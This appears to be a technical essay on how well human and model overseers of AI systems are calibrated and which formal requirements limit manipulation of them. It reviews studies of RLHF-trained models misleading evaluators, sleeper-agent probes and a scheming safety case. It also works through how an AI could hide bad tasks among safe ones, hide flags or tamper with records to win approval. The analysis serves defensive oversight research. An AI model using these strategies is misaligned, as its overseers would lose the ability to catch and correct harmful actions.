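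Suppose an AI recognizes a fraction r of n trials as tests and never misbehaves in those, but otherwise behaves as it would in use. Only the remaining trials provide evidence, so the upper limit on its rate of misbehavior in use rises from 3/n to 3/(n(1−r)). With 3,000 trials and no failures, the limit is 0.1% if the AI recognizes none of them, 1% if it recognizes 90%, and 10% if it recognizes 99%. If it recognizes all of them, the trials set no limit. The tester would see the same 3,000 successes in each case, so they need some other way to estimate r.

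## How well calibrated are real overseers of AI systems?

An overseer who misjudges how reliable an AI is can fail a calibration requirement even without being manipulated. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured such misjudgment in 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers, usually accompanied by explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now several generations old.

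Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible responses. The first number in each cell below is the calibration error in percentage points. The second is *discrimination*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

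| Model that answered | The model's own confidence | People who read its usual explanations | People who read wording that matched its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 / 0.75 | 26.4 / 0.59 | 15.0 / 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 / 0.75 | 29.1 / 0.60 | 22.5 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 / 0.78 | 16.5 / 0.59 | 11.1 / 0.69 |

With the usual explanations, people were less well calibrated than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they trusted the answers too much. In the running example, an AI that controls the reports can get every bad task approved if the specification allows a calibration error of five points or more. Every error in the table is more than ten points, so a limit loose enough for any of these judges to pass would give no protection in that example.

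Discrimination affects how much we can learn about individual cases from an overseer's credence. The honest monitor in the running example would score 0.925 on discrimination. People who read the usual explanations scored about 0.6, so their credences would poorly distinguish good answers from bad ones even if someone corrected their overconfidence.

The calibration errors might be smaller in ordinary use, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o got 85% of a broad sample of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who gave every answer an 85% chance of being right would have been correct on average in the broad sample and 22 points too confident in the experiment. This selection could explain much of the error on trivia, but not the error for PaLM 2, whose accuracy was about the same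 on the full set of questions (51%) and the selected ones (50%).

Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and those who thought they did were no better calibrated. For GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 28.9 points among people who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50% and 29.2 among the rest. We can't infer from this how actual experts would do, because nobody checked the participants' ratings of their own expertise.

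### People believe what an AI says about its own confidence

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the models' explanations and had the models rewrite them to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of the models' actual confidence. People's confidence closely followed the wording and also rose with length, but longer explanations didn't help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

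The length carried no information about whether the answer was correct, so an overseer who updated correctly would have ignored it. Because these participants were influenced by length, an AI could raise their credence just by writing more.

The same responsiveness can improve calibration if the AI is honest about its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the improvement by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. People's calibration error fell for all three models (last column of the table), and on trivia questions people ended up better calibrated than GPT-4o itself.

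These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the error for GPT-3.5 was 20.3 points instead of 15.0, which is still lower than the 26.4 with ordinary explanations.

Matching the wording did not help people choose the right answers to the multiple-choice questions themselves. They were better at recognizing when the model was likely to be wrong, but didn't know enough to correct it. This matters less for an overseer whose only job is to stop bad tasks, since they don't need to know what the AI should have done instead.

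This experiment shows that people are easy to influence, but it isn't evidence of manipulation by an AI, because the researchers chose the wording. An AI optimizing for approval could exploit the same weakness by always sounding sure.

Another approach is to correct people's trust while they use a system. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that compares an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, and intervenes when the gap is too large. In 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of excessive trust where they were used. This doesn't show that anyone became better calibrated, because the trustworthiness estimate comes from an observer's judgments, not from how often the system was right. A correction can also narrow the gap by raising that estimate, without changing the user's trust.

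### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Lang and colleagues' theory of partially informed evaluators predicts that training on human approval could widen the gap between how good an AI's work looks and how good it is. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long stories and 10 students to judge computer programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and saw outputs from models before and after training.

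Training made the outputs more popular but barely more accurate. The table shows the *false-approval rate*, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted:

| Task and source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, from a model of how people judge this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, from a model of general human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, from passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

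The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase. Some wrong answers came with invented evidence that evaluators found convincing, and some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

A permission requirement instead limits the share of *accepted* outputs that are wrong, which also depends on how many outputs were wrong before review. Suppose 10% of programs are wrong and evaluators accept all the correct ones. The rise in false approvals from 29.6% to 47.9% would then increase the share of accepted programs that are wrong from 3.2% to 5.1%, just above a tolerance of 5%. If half the programs were wrong, the share would rise from 23% to 32%.

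The study provides little evidence about calibration. Evaluators stated their confidence, but the payment scheme for evaluating programs discouraged them from choosing 50%, and Wen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities.

Later work has cast doubt on how typical this training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to fewer than 500. They estimate that this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from the text. The models that supplied the reward didn't see the stories at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was right. This left the AI with little to learn except how to be persuasive.

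Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three settings, stories with general preferences, using a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had hardly changed in the original study.

Their follow-up test doesn't support their claim that the missing text alone caused the original result. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the choice of model or one of the smaller changes must have mattered too.

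Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study with human evaluators, and they agree that optimizing for human feedback gives an AI an incentive to mislead. The evaluators did accept more wrong outputs after the AI was trained, but it is now much less certain how often ordinary training produces outputs like these. The study is therefore better evidence of people's weaknesses as judges than of the usual effects of RLHF.

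### Persuasion without a right answer

An AI that can talk to its overseer can argue for approval. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

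Elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The second result is more relevant to an approval threshold, because approval depends on whether someone changes sides rather than on how far opinions move on average.

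The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of mind. If overseers are no better at noticing false claims, those in an AI's report could raise their credence as much as true ones.

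In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. So the AI could change people's behavior as well as their stated views.

In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect on donations. But the later decline does little to help an overseer who has to approve or stop a task during the conversation, before the effect has had time to fade.

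None of this measures how well a trained overseer would resist. Several differences matter:

- Agreement with a policy is not a credence in a fact. There was no outcome to compare it with, so the experiments can't show whether anyone became better or worse calibrated.
- Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI, and their job was to discuss a policy, not to check someone's work.
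- The coaching went to debaters, to make them more persuasive. It didn't make a statistically significant difference, but this tells us nothing about whether training helps people to *resist* persuasion.

The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). This doesn't show that expertise helped them resist the AI, because the lead could also be smaller if human persuaders did better with these participants.

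The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, so the experiments show that it can change people's minds but don't show that it would try to do so to avoid oversight.

### Models as judges and monitors

A monitoring model can replace a human overseer, and designers can measure its errors on far more cases than a human's. The experiment with trivia questions includes a simple example, in which Steyvers and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence by showing it its own answer and asking whether the answer was true or false. GPT-4o's calibration error was 14.1 points, not much better than the 16.5 for people who read its usual explanations. But it was much better at telling which answers were likely to be wrong, with a discrimination of 0.78 against their 0.59.

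GPT-4o's errors also mostly went in the safer direction. Calibration error counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but a permission requirement fails only if the overseer is too confident that a task is safe. GPT-4o was usually underconfident in its answers. As an overseer, it would have stopped some good ones and let through fewer bad ones than its calibration error alone might suggest. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 tended to be overconfident, so a specification can't assume that a model judge will be underconfident.

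Answering trivia gives a model no incentive to hide its mistakes, and a monitor that works in one setting may fail in another. Wen and colleagues tested a *probe*, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of misbehavior. Other researchers had used a similar probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it sees a certain trigger. That probe distinguished flawed programs almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. On the model from the study of human approval, the best probe that Wen and colleagues found did little better than chance.

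The doubts about that study's training apply here too, but the result still shows how misleading a monitor's test score can be. An overseer who relied on the old score would trust clean reports too much, like the earlier overseer whose AI had started to hide flags.

These scores measure only discrimination. To set a credence threshold, a designer would also need to know how well calibrated the monitor is and whether its calibration stays the same on a new model.

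### What one safety case assumes about human oversight

Developers have started to write *safety cases*, structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. In one, Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The company reasons that the model would need both to understand its own situation and to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and that it lacks at least one of these abilities.

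Google DeepMind argues that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need to be just as skilled to sabotage it.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining this argument, as reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found no worked examples, case studies or empirical evidence for the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, and described the claim as an intuitive analogy.

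They also give counterexamples. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, a single change that got through ordinary controls was enough to cause the damage, without any stealth. Both were accidents, so they don't show how well oversight works against an AI that is trying to avoid detection, but a deliberate saboteur would presumably be harder to stop.

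The comparison with employees may also be too favorable to the overseers. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI can work faster and produce more than people can realistically review. Errors are more likely to be correlated across copies of an AI, so reviewers who miss a problem in the work of one copy may miss it in the others. Reviewers may also tire of alerts, work under time pressure, defer to the machine or fall for misleading outputs.

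Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to make a deployment decision or had written it only as research. They regard its gaps as typical of the field. Their objections are reasons for doubt, but they don't measure how often reviewers at Google DeepMind approve something harmful. The safety case also doesn't clearly specify what the oversight consists of, so an outsider can't work out what credence in safety a reviewer's approval would justify.

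## Which stronger requirements limit manipulation, and at what cost?

Under a 5% tolerance, an AI can get a calibrated overseer to approve 47 of every 100 bad tasks, because the permission requirement limits only the share of approved tasks that are bad.

### Counting misses among warranted tasks

A designer can instead limit the share of *warranted* tasks that escape notice. Call this the *detection requirement*: in at least a share 1−δ of warranted tasks, the overseer's credence in warrant is at least θ, or

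P(credence ≥ θ | w) ≥ 1−δ

This is the alert requirement with an allowance for misses. If θ is above the tolerance of the permission requirement, the overseer stops every task that reaches θ, so the AI can get at most a share δ of the bad tasks approved. With δ at 10% and θ at 50%:

| Base rate of warrant | Bad tasks per 1,000 | AI can pass under the permission requirement | AI can pass if the detection requirement also applies |
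|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 47 | 10 |
| 5% | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | 2 |

The honest monitor can meet this requirement, unlike a tolerance low enough to limit the AI to ten bad tasks. An AI that knows which tasks are bad and hides as many as it can would now leave the human with 900 − 10 × 19 = 710 units per 1,000 tasks, more than the 665 from the honest monitor.

The price is false alarms. If credences are calibrated, at least a fraction θ of the tasks that reach the threshold warrant intervention. Each warranted task among them can therefore bring along at most (1−θ)/θ safe ones. Since only a share π of all tasks is warranted, false alarms can reach at most

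π(1−θ)/θ

of all tasks. At a base rate of 10%, this gives:

| Threshold θ | Most false alarms, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 67% | 5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

In the first row, the overseer may stop every safe task. An overseer with no information has a credence of 10%, the base rate, in every case, and so meets the requirement without detecting anything. θ therefore has to be above the base rate.

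A high threshold limits false alarms, but an honest monitor may be unable to meet it. If 2% of tasks warrant intervention, a flag from the honest monitor supports a credence of 27% that the flagged task is one of them. If 0.1% do, the flag supports a credence of 1.8%, and stopping every flagged task means stopping about 55 safe tasks for each bad one. That is worthwhile only if a bad task does more than 55 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

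Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* that suggests a more basic objection. A forecaster predicts a 20% chance of rain for each of ten winter days in one city, and it rains on two of them. Nobody could have known in advance which two days would be wet, so the forecasts were as good as possible, yet the credence in rain on each wet day was only 20%. They argue that it is unreasonable to expect accuracy on a group that we can identify only afterwards. Warranted tasks can be such a group.

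This is a good argument against blaming the forecaster, but it is less reassuring for a designer. If nobody can tell dangerous tasks from safe ones in advance, the overseer can protect people only by stopping every task, and a specification should make that clear.

Auditing the requirement takes a lot of work because an auditor has to find warranted tasks that the overseer missed. To be 95% confident that the overseer misses at most 10% of warranted tasks, the auditor needs a random sample of 29 of them with no misses. Finding 29 means fully investigating about 290 tasks if 10% of all tasks are warranted, and about 29,000 if 0.1% are. Planting known bad tasks takes less work, but the AI might recognize them.

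The AI can also choose which 10% to hide, and may choose the tasks that are most harmful to hide. Barber and colleagues' arithmetic for protecting small groups applies here too. If these tasks make up a tenth of the warranted ones, δ has to be 1% overall to ensure that the AI hides at most 10% of them. A designer who can identify these tasks in advance can set a separate limit on them instead.

### Calibration within many groups

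*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a chosen class, and the groups may overlap. For oversight, the class might contain every group of tasks that a short rule, such as "changes access permissions and runs at night", can define from the tasks' descriptions.

Requiring calibration within groups of similar tasks limits which safe tasks the AI can use as cover. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks change access permissions, half of those are bad, and the other 800 tasks are all safe. Suppose also that the AI needs nineteen safe tasks to hide each bad one. Under ordinary calibration, it can use all 900 safe tasks to hide 47 bad ones. If forecasts must also be calibrated among permission changes, it can use only the 100 safe permission changes, which hide about five bad ones.

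The improvement depends on how the share of bad tasks varies between groups. If 10% of the tasks in every group were bad, the AI could again pass 47%, because it could mix good and bad tasks within each group in the same proportions as before. The AI must also have no control over which group a task belongs to. If it can describe a permission change as routine maintenance, it can move bad tasks into groups with more good tasks to mix them with.

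Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm works by repeated correction:

1. Start with any predictor, such as one that always says 10%.
2. Look for a group in the class, and a prediction given to some of its members, where the actual frequency among those members is too far from the prediction.
3. Move those predictions toward the actual frequency.
4. Repeat until no such group remains.

Each correction makes the predictions more accurate overall, which limits how many corrections are possible. Because the algorithm decides what to check next after seeing earlier results from the same data, it could correct random noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any single example can influence the result.

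#### Groups that nobody named

The guarantee covers only groups in the class that are above a minimum size. Suppose all the bad tasks contain a subtle flaw that the AI can recognize but no rule in the class can detect. The AI can then hide them among safe tasks that every rule classifies the same way. Adding "tasks that warrant intervention" to the class would solve this, but the designer would first need a rule that identifies those tasks.

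Listing more groups soon becomes impractical. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce about 3.5 billion possible groups, because a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each attribute. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that guarantees from the usual correction loop apply only to groups that someone specified in advance or that the loop singled out for correction.

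The designer also cannot ask for calibration on every possible task. Barber and colleagues explain that the corresponding guarantee for prediction ranges is impossible without assumptions, because any new case could be an exception unless similar cases are known to behave similarly. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reports similar impossibility results for ranges meant to contain a conditional average. The probability that a task with particular characteristics warrants intervention is such an average. Barber and colleagues suggest applying the guarantee only to groups of similar cases, such as patients within a certain distance of one another. They show that the trade-off depends on the complexity of the class of groups.

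#### What multicalibration costs

Requiring multicalibration has bigger drawbacks than lost accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any set of competing predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has a squared error almost as low as that of the best competitor. But an AI seeking approval has no reason to choose that predictor over another multicalibrated one that wins more approvals.

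Data and computation cost more. If α is the permitted error and every group contains at least a share γ of the population, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5)

Doubling the number of groups adds few examples, but halving the permitted error requires about 45 times as many examples. The running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, and a general shortcut would also solve a learning problem that computer scientists consider very hard.

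Later work defines the error α differently, so its figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) reported that existing efficient methods needed about 1/α¹⁰ examples or more. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reduces this to about 1/α³, the best possible rate, for a designer who already has a routine that finds the best-fitting rule in the class. Halving the error then takes eight times as many examples, rather than a thousand times as many.

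The same paper shows that measuring the multicalibration error of a given predictor can be computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated one. So if an AI developer hands an auditor a finished monitoring model, the auditor may find it easier to build a compliant monitor than to check the developer's.

An auditor who can measure the error still has to choose how much weight to give small groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) warns that the usual measure can be small even when predictions for a small group are badly wrong. Suppose 1% of tasks form a group in which every task is bad, but the overseer's credence in warrant is 5% for each. The group adds less than one percentage point to the error measured over all tasks. The paper therefore also divides each group's error by the group's size and reports the worst result, which here would be 95 points.

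All of this assumes that new tasks resemble the examples. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) describes a simple method for when an adversary may choose the sequence of tasks and the groups don't depend on the forecast. The method runs a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of group memberships. Ten overlapping groups give 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 tasks would provide on average less than one task for each. The guarantee would mean little until the AI had completed many thousands of tasks.

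### Calibration only where it changes a decision

An overseer who can only approve or stop a task needs less than full calibration. Tang and colleagues' condition, *decision calibration*, requires forecasts to be right only on average among the cases that lead to the same action. For example, forecasts of 1% and 4% could both be wrong, as long as the errors cancel among the approved tasks.

Tang and colleagues prove that this is enough for the no-regret guarantee. If decision calibration holds only approximately, the most an overseer could gain by systematically replacing one action with another is proportional to the calibration error. The result also covers several overseers with different payoffs, provided the forecasts are right on average for each of their actions.

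But this requirement does not stop the AI from mixing good and bad tasks. Tang and colleagues show that any decision-calibrated predictor can be converted into a fully calibrated one that gives the sender the same expected payoff. For approvals, the conversion replaces all the forecasts that lead to approval with their average. The AI can therefore still pass 47 of the 100 bad tasks, or 58 if the specification allows one percentage point of error.

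With a single receiver (the overseer), a sender (the AI) who uses the algorithm does almost as well as one who knows all the true probabilities but is limited to reports based on the same class of predictors. The overseer has no regret because the guarantee compares their actions only with other responses to the same reports, which the AI chose.

Decision calibration is still useful for protecting groups because it requires fewer checks than multicalibration. Suppose a specification requires forecasts to be right on average among the approved tasks in each named group. Since every approved task has a forecast of at most 5%, at most 5% of the approved tasks in each group can be bad. Multicalibration gave the same limit on hidden tasks in the access permissions example, but here the designer has to check only two averages per group instead of one for every possible forecast.

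A sender can still manipulate the receiver with forecasts near the threshold. In an example from Tang and colleagues, an outcome has a 50% chance of occurring in every case, and the receiver takes one action when the forecast is below 50% and another when it is above. Forecasts of 49% and 51% are each off by only one percentage point, but they lead to different actions in every case, and the sender's payoff is 1 under one forecast and 0 under the other.

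Tang and colleagues also study receivers whose choices change gradually, so a slightly lower forecast makes approval only slightly more likely. This removes the jump in approval, but such an overseer sometimes takes the worse action, and the sender can still optimize against it. Random approvals would also bring back the earlier problem in which a requested session could meet the threshold before the decision but exceed the tolerated risk once approved.

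### Acting on the worst plausible theory

The requirements so far depend on credences matching the facts. An overseer who doesn't know the AI's policy could instead require the threshold to be met under every policy, as the A operator in PLTLK does, but this is often impossible to satisfy. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes considering only the plausible theories of how the world works.

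They compare this to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, the others may outvote the one who is right. If it acts on the highest estimate, it won't underestimate the risk, because the correct member's estimate can't be higher than that.

Bengio and colleagues give each theory a prior probability and update it as evidence arrives. They then rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a certain fraction, the cut-off, of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. An automatic guardrail rejects any action that is too risky according to at least one remaining theory.

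The guarantee doesn't require the observations to be independent. Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of 10%, and we accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. If the cut-off is below 10% × 5% = 0.5%, then with probability at least 95% the true theory never drops off the list. While it stays on the list, the highest risk estimate from any listed theory is at least as high as the true risk.

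This would help the earlier overseer, who was 90% sure of honest reports and otherwise expected the AI to hide every flag. After a clean report, the average credence in warrant is 2.2%, low enough to permit the task, but the worst plausible theory gives 10%, which is too high. The overseer therefore stops every task until the first flag rules out the theory that the AI hides them all. With an honest monitor, the first flag takes seven or eight tasks to arrive on average, so little work is lost.

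The requirement is much more restrictive if the AI might change its behavior. One theory is that the AI has reported honestly until now but will hide flags from the current task onward. This theory fits the record as well as the theory that the AI is always honest, because both predict the same past reports. If it is on the list, the overseer must stop the current task even after a clean report. The same applies at the next task if the list includes the theory that the AI starts hiding flags then.

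The overseer can't keep stopping tasks for this reason forever, because the prior probabilities of all the possible switching dates add up to at most 1. The probabilities of late enough dates therefore fall below any fixed cut-off, and the overseer starts to approve tasks. But the guarantee doesn't cover a switch at one of those dates, because its prior probability is too low. The overseer must either stop every task or leave late switches uncovered.

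Bengio and colleagues' experiment shows the same tension. A simulated agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards. If a reward exceeded a certain level, there was an "explosion" and the episode ended, so that seeking reward conflicted with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 choices each:

- With a very low cut-off, the guardrail kept many theories and rejected almost every action. There were few explosions but also little reward.
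- With a cut-off close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent.
- In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that simply averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer worst-case credence to an average when both safety and useful work matter. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe actions might help. Calculating the plausible theories for a realistic system is also an open problem.

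Worst-case credence does have one advantage against manipulation. Suppose an AI can tamper with the records of harm. The theory that harm is what happens and the theory that harm is what the records show predict the same data as long as the records are accurate, so both are very likely to stay on the list if the cut-off is low enough. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After successful tampering, the false records would count as evidence for the wrong theory.

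### Tightening approval after each failure

Instead of deciding in advance how cautious to be, an overseer can adjust to results. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, prove a guarantee for a very simple rule of this kind. For approvals, the overseer approves a task if its forecast risk is below a threshold, then updates the threshold:

new threshold = old threshold + η · (target − loss)

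Here the loss is 1 if the overseer has just approved a bad task and 0 otherwise, the target is the average loss they are willing to accept, and η sets how fast the threshold moves.

Suppose the threshold starts at 5%, η is 0.01 and the target is 1% of all tasks. Each bad approval lowers the threshold by 0.99 percentage points, and every other task raises it by 0.01 points. Once the threshold reaches zero, the overseer stops everything until it recovers. Lekeufack and colleagues' theorem then limits the average loss over t tasks to

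0.01 + 6/t

so the overseer approves at most 16 bad tasks in the first 1,000. The extra six come from the distance between the starting threshold and zero, which allows for five bad approvals, and one more for overshooting.

The result doesn't require the forecasts to be calibrated or the overseer to know anything about the AI's policy. It holds for every possible sequence of tasks because the threshold is adjusted for past losses. A more dishonest AI makes the threshold fall sooner.

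The theorem assumes that stopping is safe and that the overseer sees the loss after each decision. If the AI can hide the damage from a bad task, the threshold keeps rising while the losses accumulate. The guarantee also covers only averages, so it offers little protection if one of the 16 bad tasks could be catastrophic. In Lekeufack and colleagues' simulation, a robot moving among pedestrians collided with them when η was too low, because it adapted too slowly.

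The human may also lose a lot of useful work. If the threshold is just above zero, a single bad approval stops roughly the next 99 tasks, most of which are safe. An AI could use this to obstruct the human.

### Reports at least as informative as an honest one

We counted a policy as manipulative if the AI chose it to win approval and it left the human worse off than an honest report would have. A specification can rule out that loss by requiring the AI's reports to be at least as informative as an honest baseline. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) studies Bayesian persuasion under limits of this kind, which could represent a legal minimum for disclosure.

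In the paper's terms, one report is more informative than another if every decision maker whose payoffs are linear in the unknown state would prefer the first. When a task either warrants intervention or doesn't, each action's expected payoff is linear in the probability that intervention is warranted. The ranking therefore applies to every overseer who updates correctly and acts on the result, whatever the stakes.

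With the honest monitor as the baseline, the human must get at least 665 units per 1,000 tasks. The AI can approve at most 900 safe tasks, so the bad ones can cost at most 235 units, which allows for about 12 of them. An AI that knows which tasks are bad can reach this limit by passing on every clean report and dividing the flags into two kinds:

| Report | Safe tasks | Bad tasks | Credence in warrant | Decision |
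|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 855 | 10 | 1.2% | Approve |
| Flag, probably a false alarm | 45 | 2.4 | 5% | Approve |
| Flag, confirmed | 0 | 87.6 | 100% | Stop |

The human is exactly as well off as with the honest monitor. The AI gets two or three extra bad tasks approved, but to do so it must also identify the monitor's 45 false alarms.

The requirement can also exclude helpful reports. The short summary that left an error-prone user slightly better off than a full manual would fail because it contains less information. Other reports are neither more nor less informative than the baseline. An AI that mixes 47 bad tasks with the safe ones gives worse information than the honest monitor to an overseer who stops tasks at a credence of 5%. But an overseer who intervenes only when certain would prefer that AI, because it identifies the other 53 bad tasks with certainty and the honest monitor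 never identifies any with certainty. A specification based on this ranking has to reject both kinds of report or name the overseer whose payoffs matter.

Someone also has to supply the baseline. If it comes from a separate monitor whose output the AI can't alter, the designer can simply show that output to the overseer alongside the AI's own report. Extra information can't hurt a perfect reasoner, but it might hurt real people. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made participants more confident without improving their judgment. If only the AI understands the tasks well enough to report on them, there is no independent baseline to compare its report with.

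Even a separate monitor's output may not be a fixed standard. Suppose the AI learns to write its bad tasks in forms that the monitor often misses, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 45%. The AI passes on every report unchanged, so its reports are exactly as informative as the monitor's. But 45 bad tasks now go ahead, which cancels the entire value of the 855 safe tasks with clean reports. The baseline therefore has to be a fixed level of performance, such as catching 90% of bad tasks with false alarms on 5% of safe ones. Someone must keep measuring performance on current tasks, which requires the same costly search for missed cases as the detection requirement.
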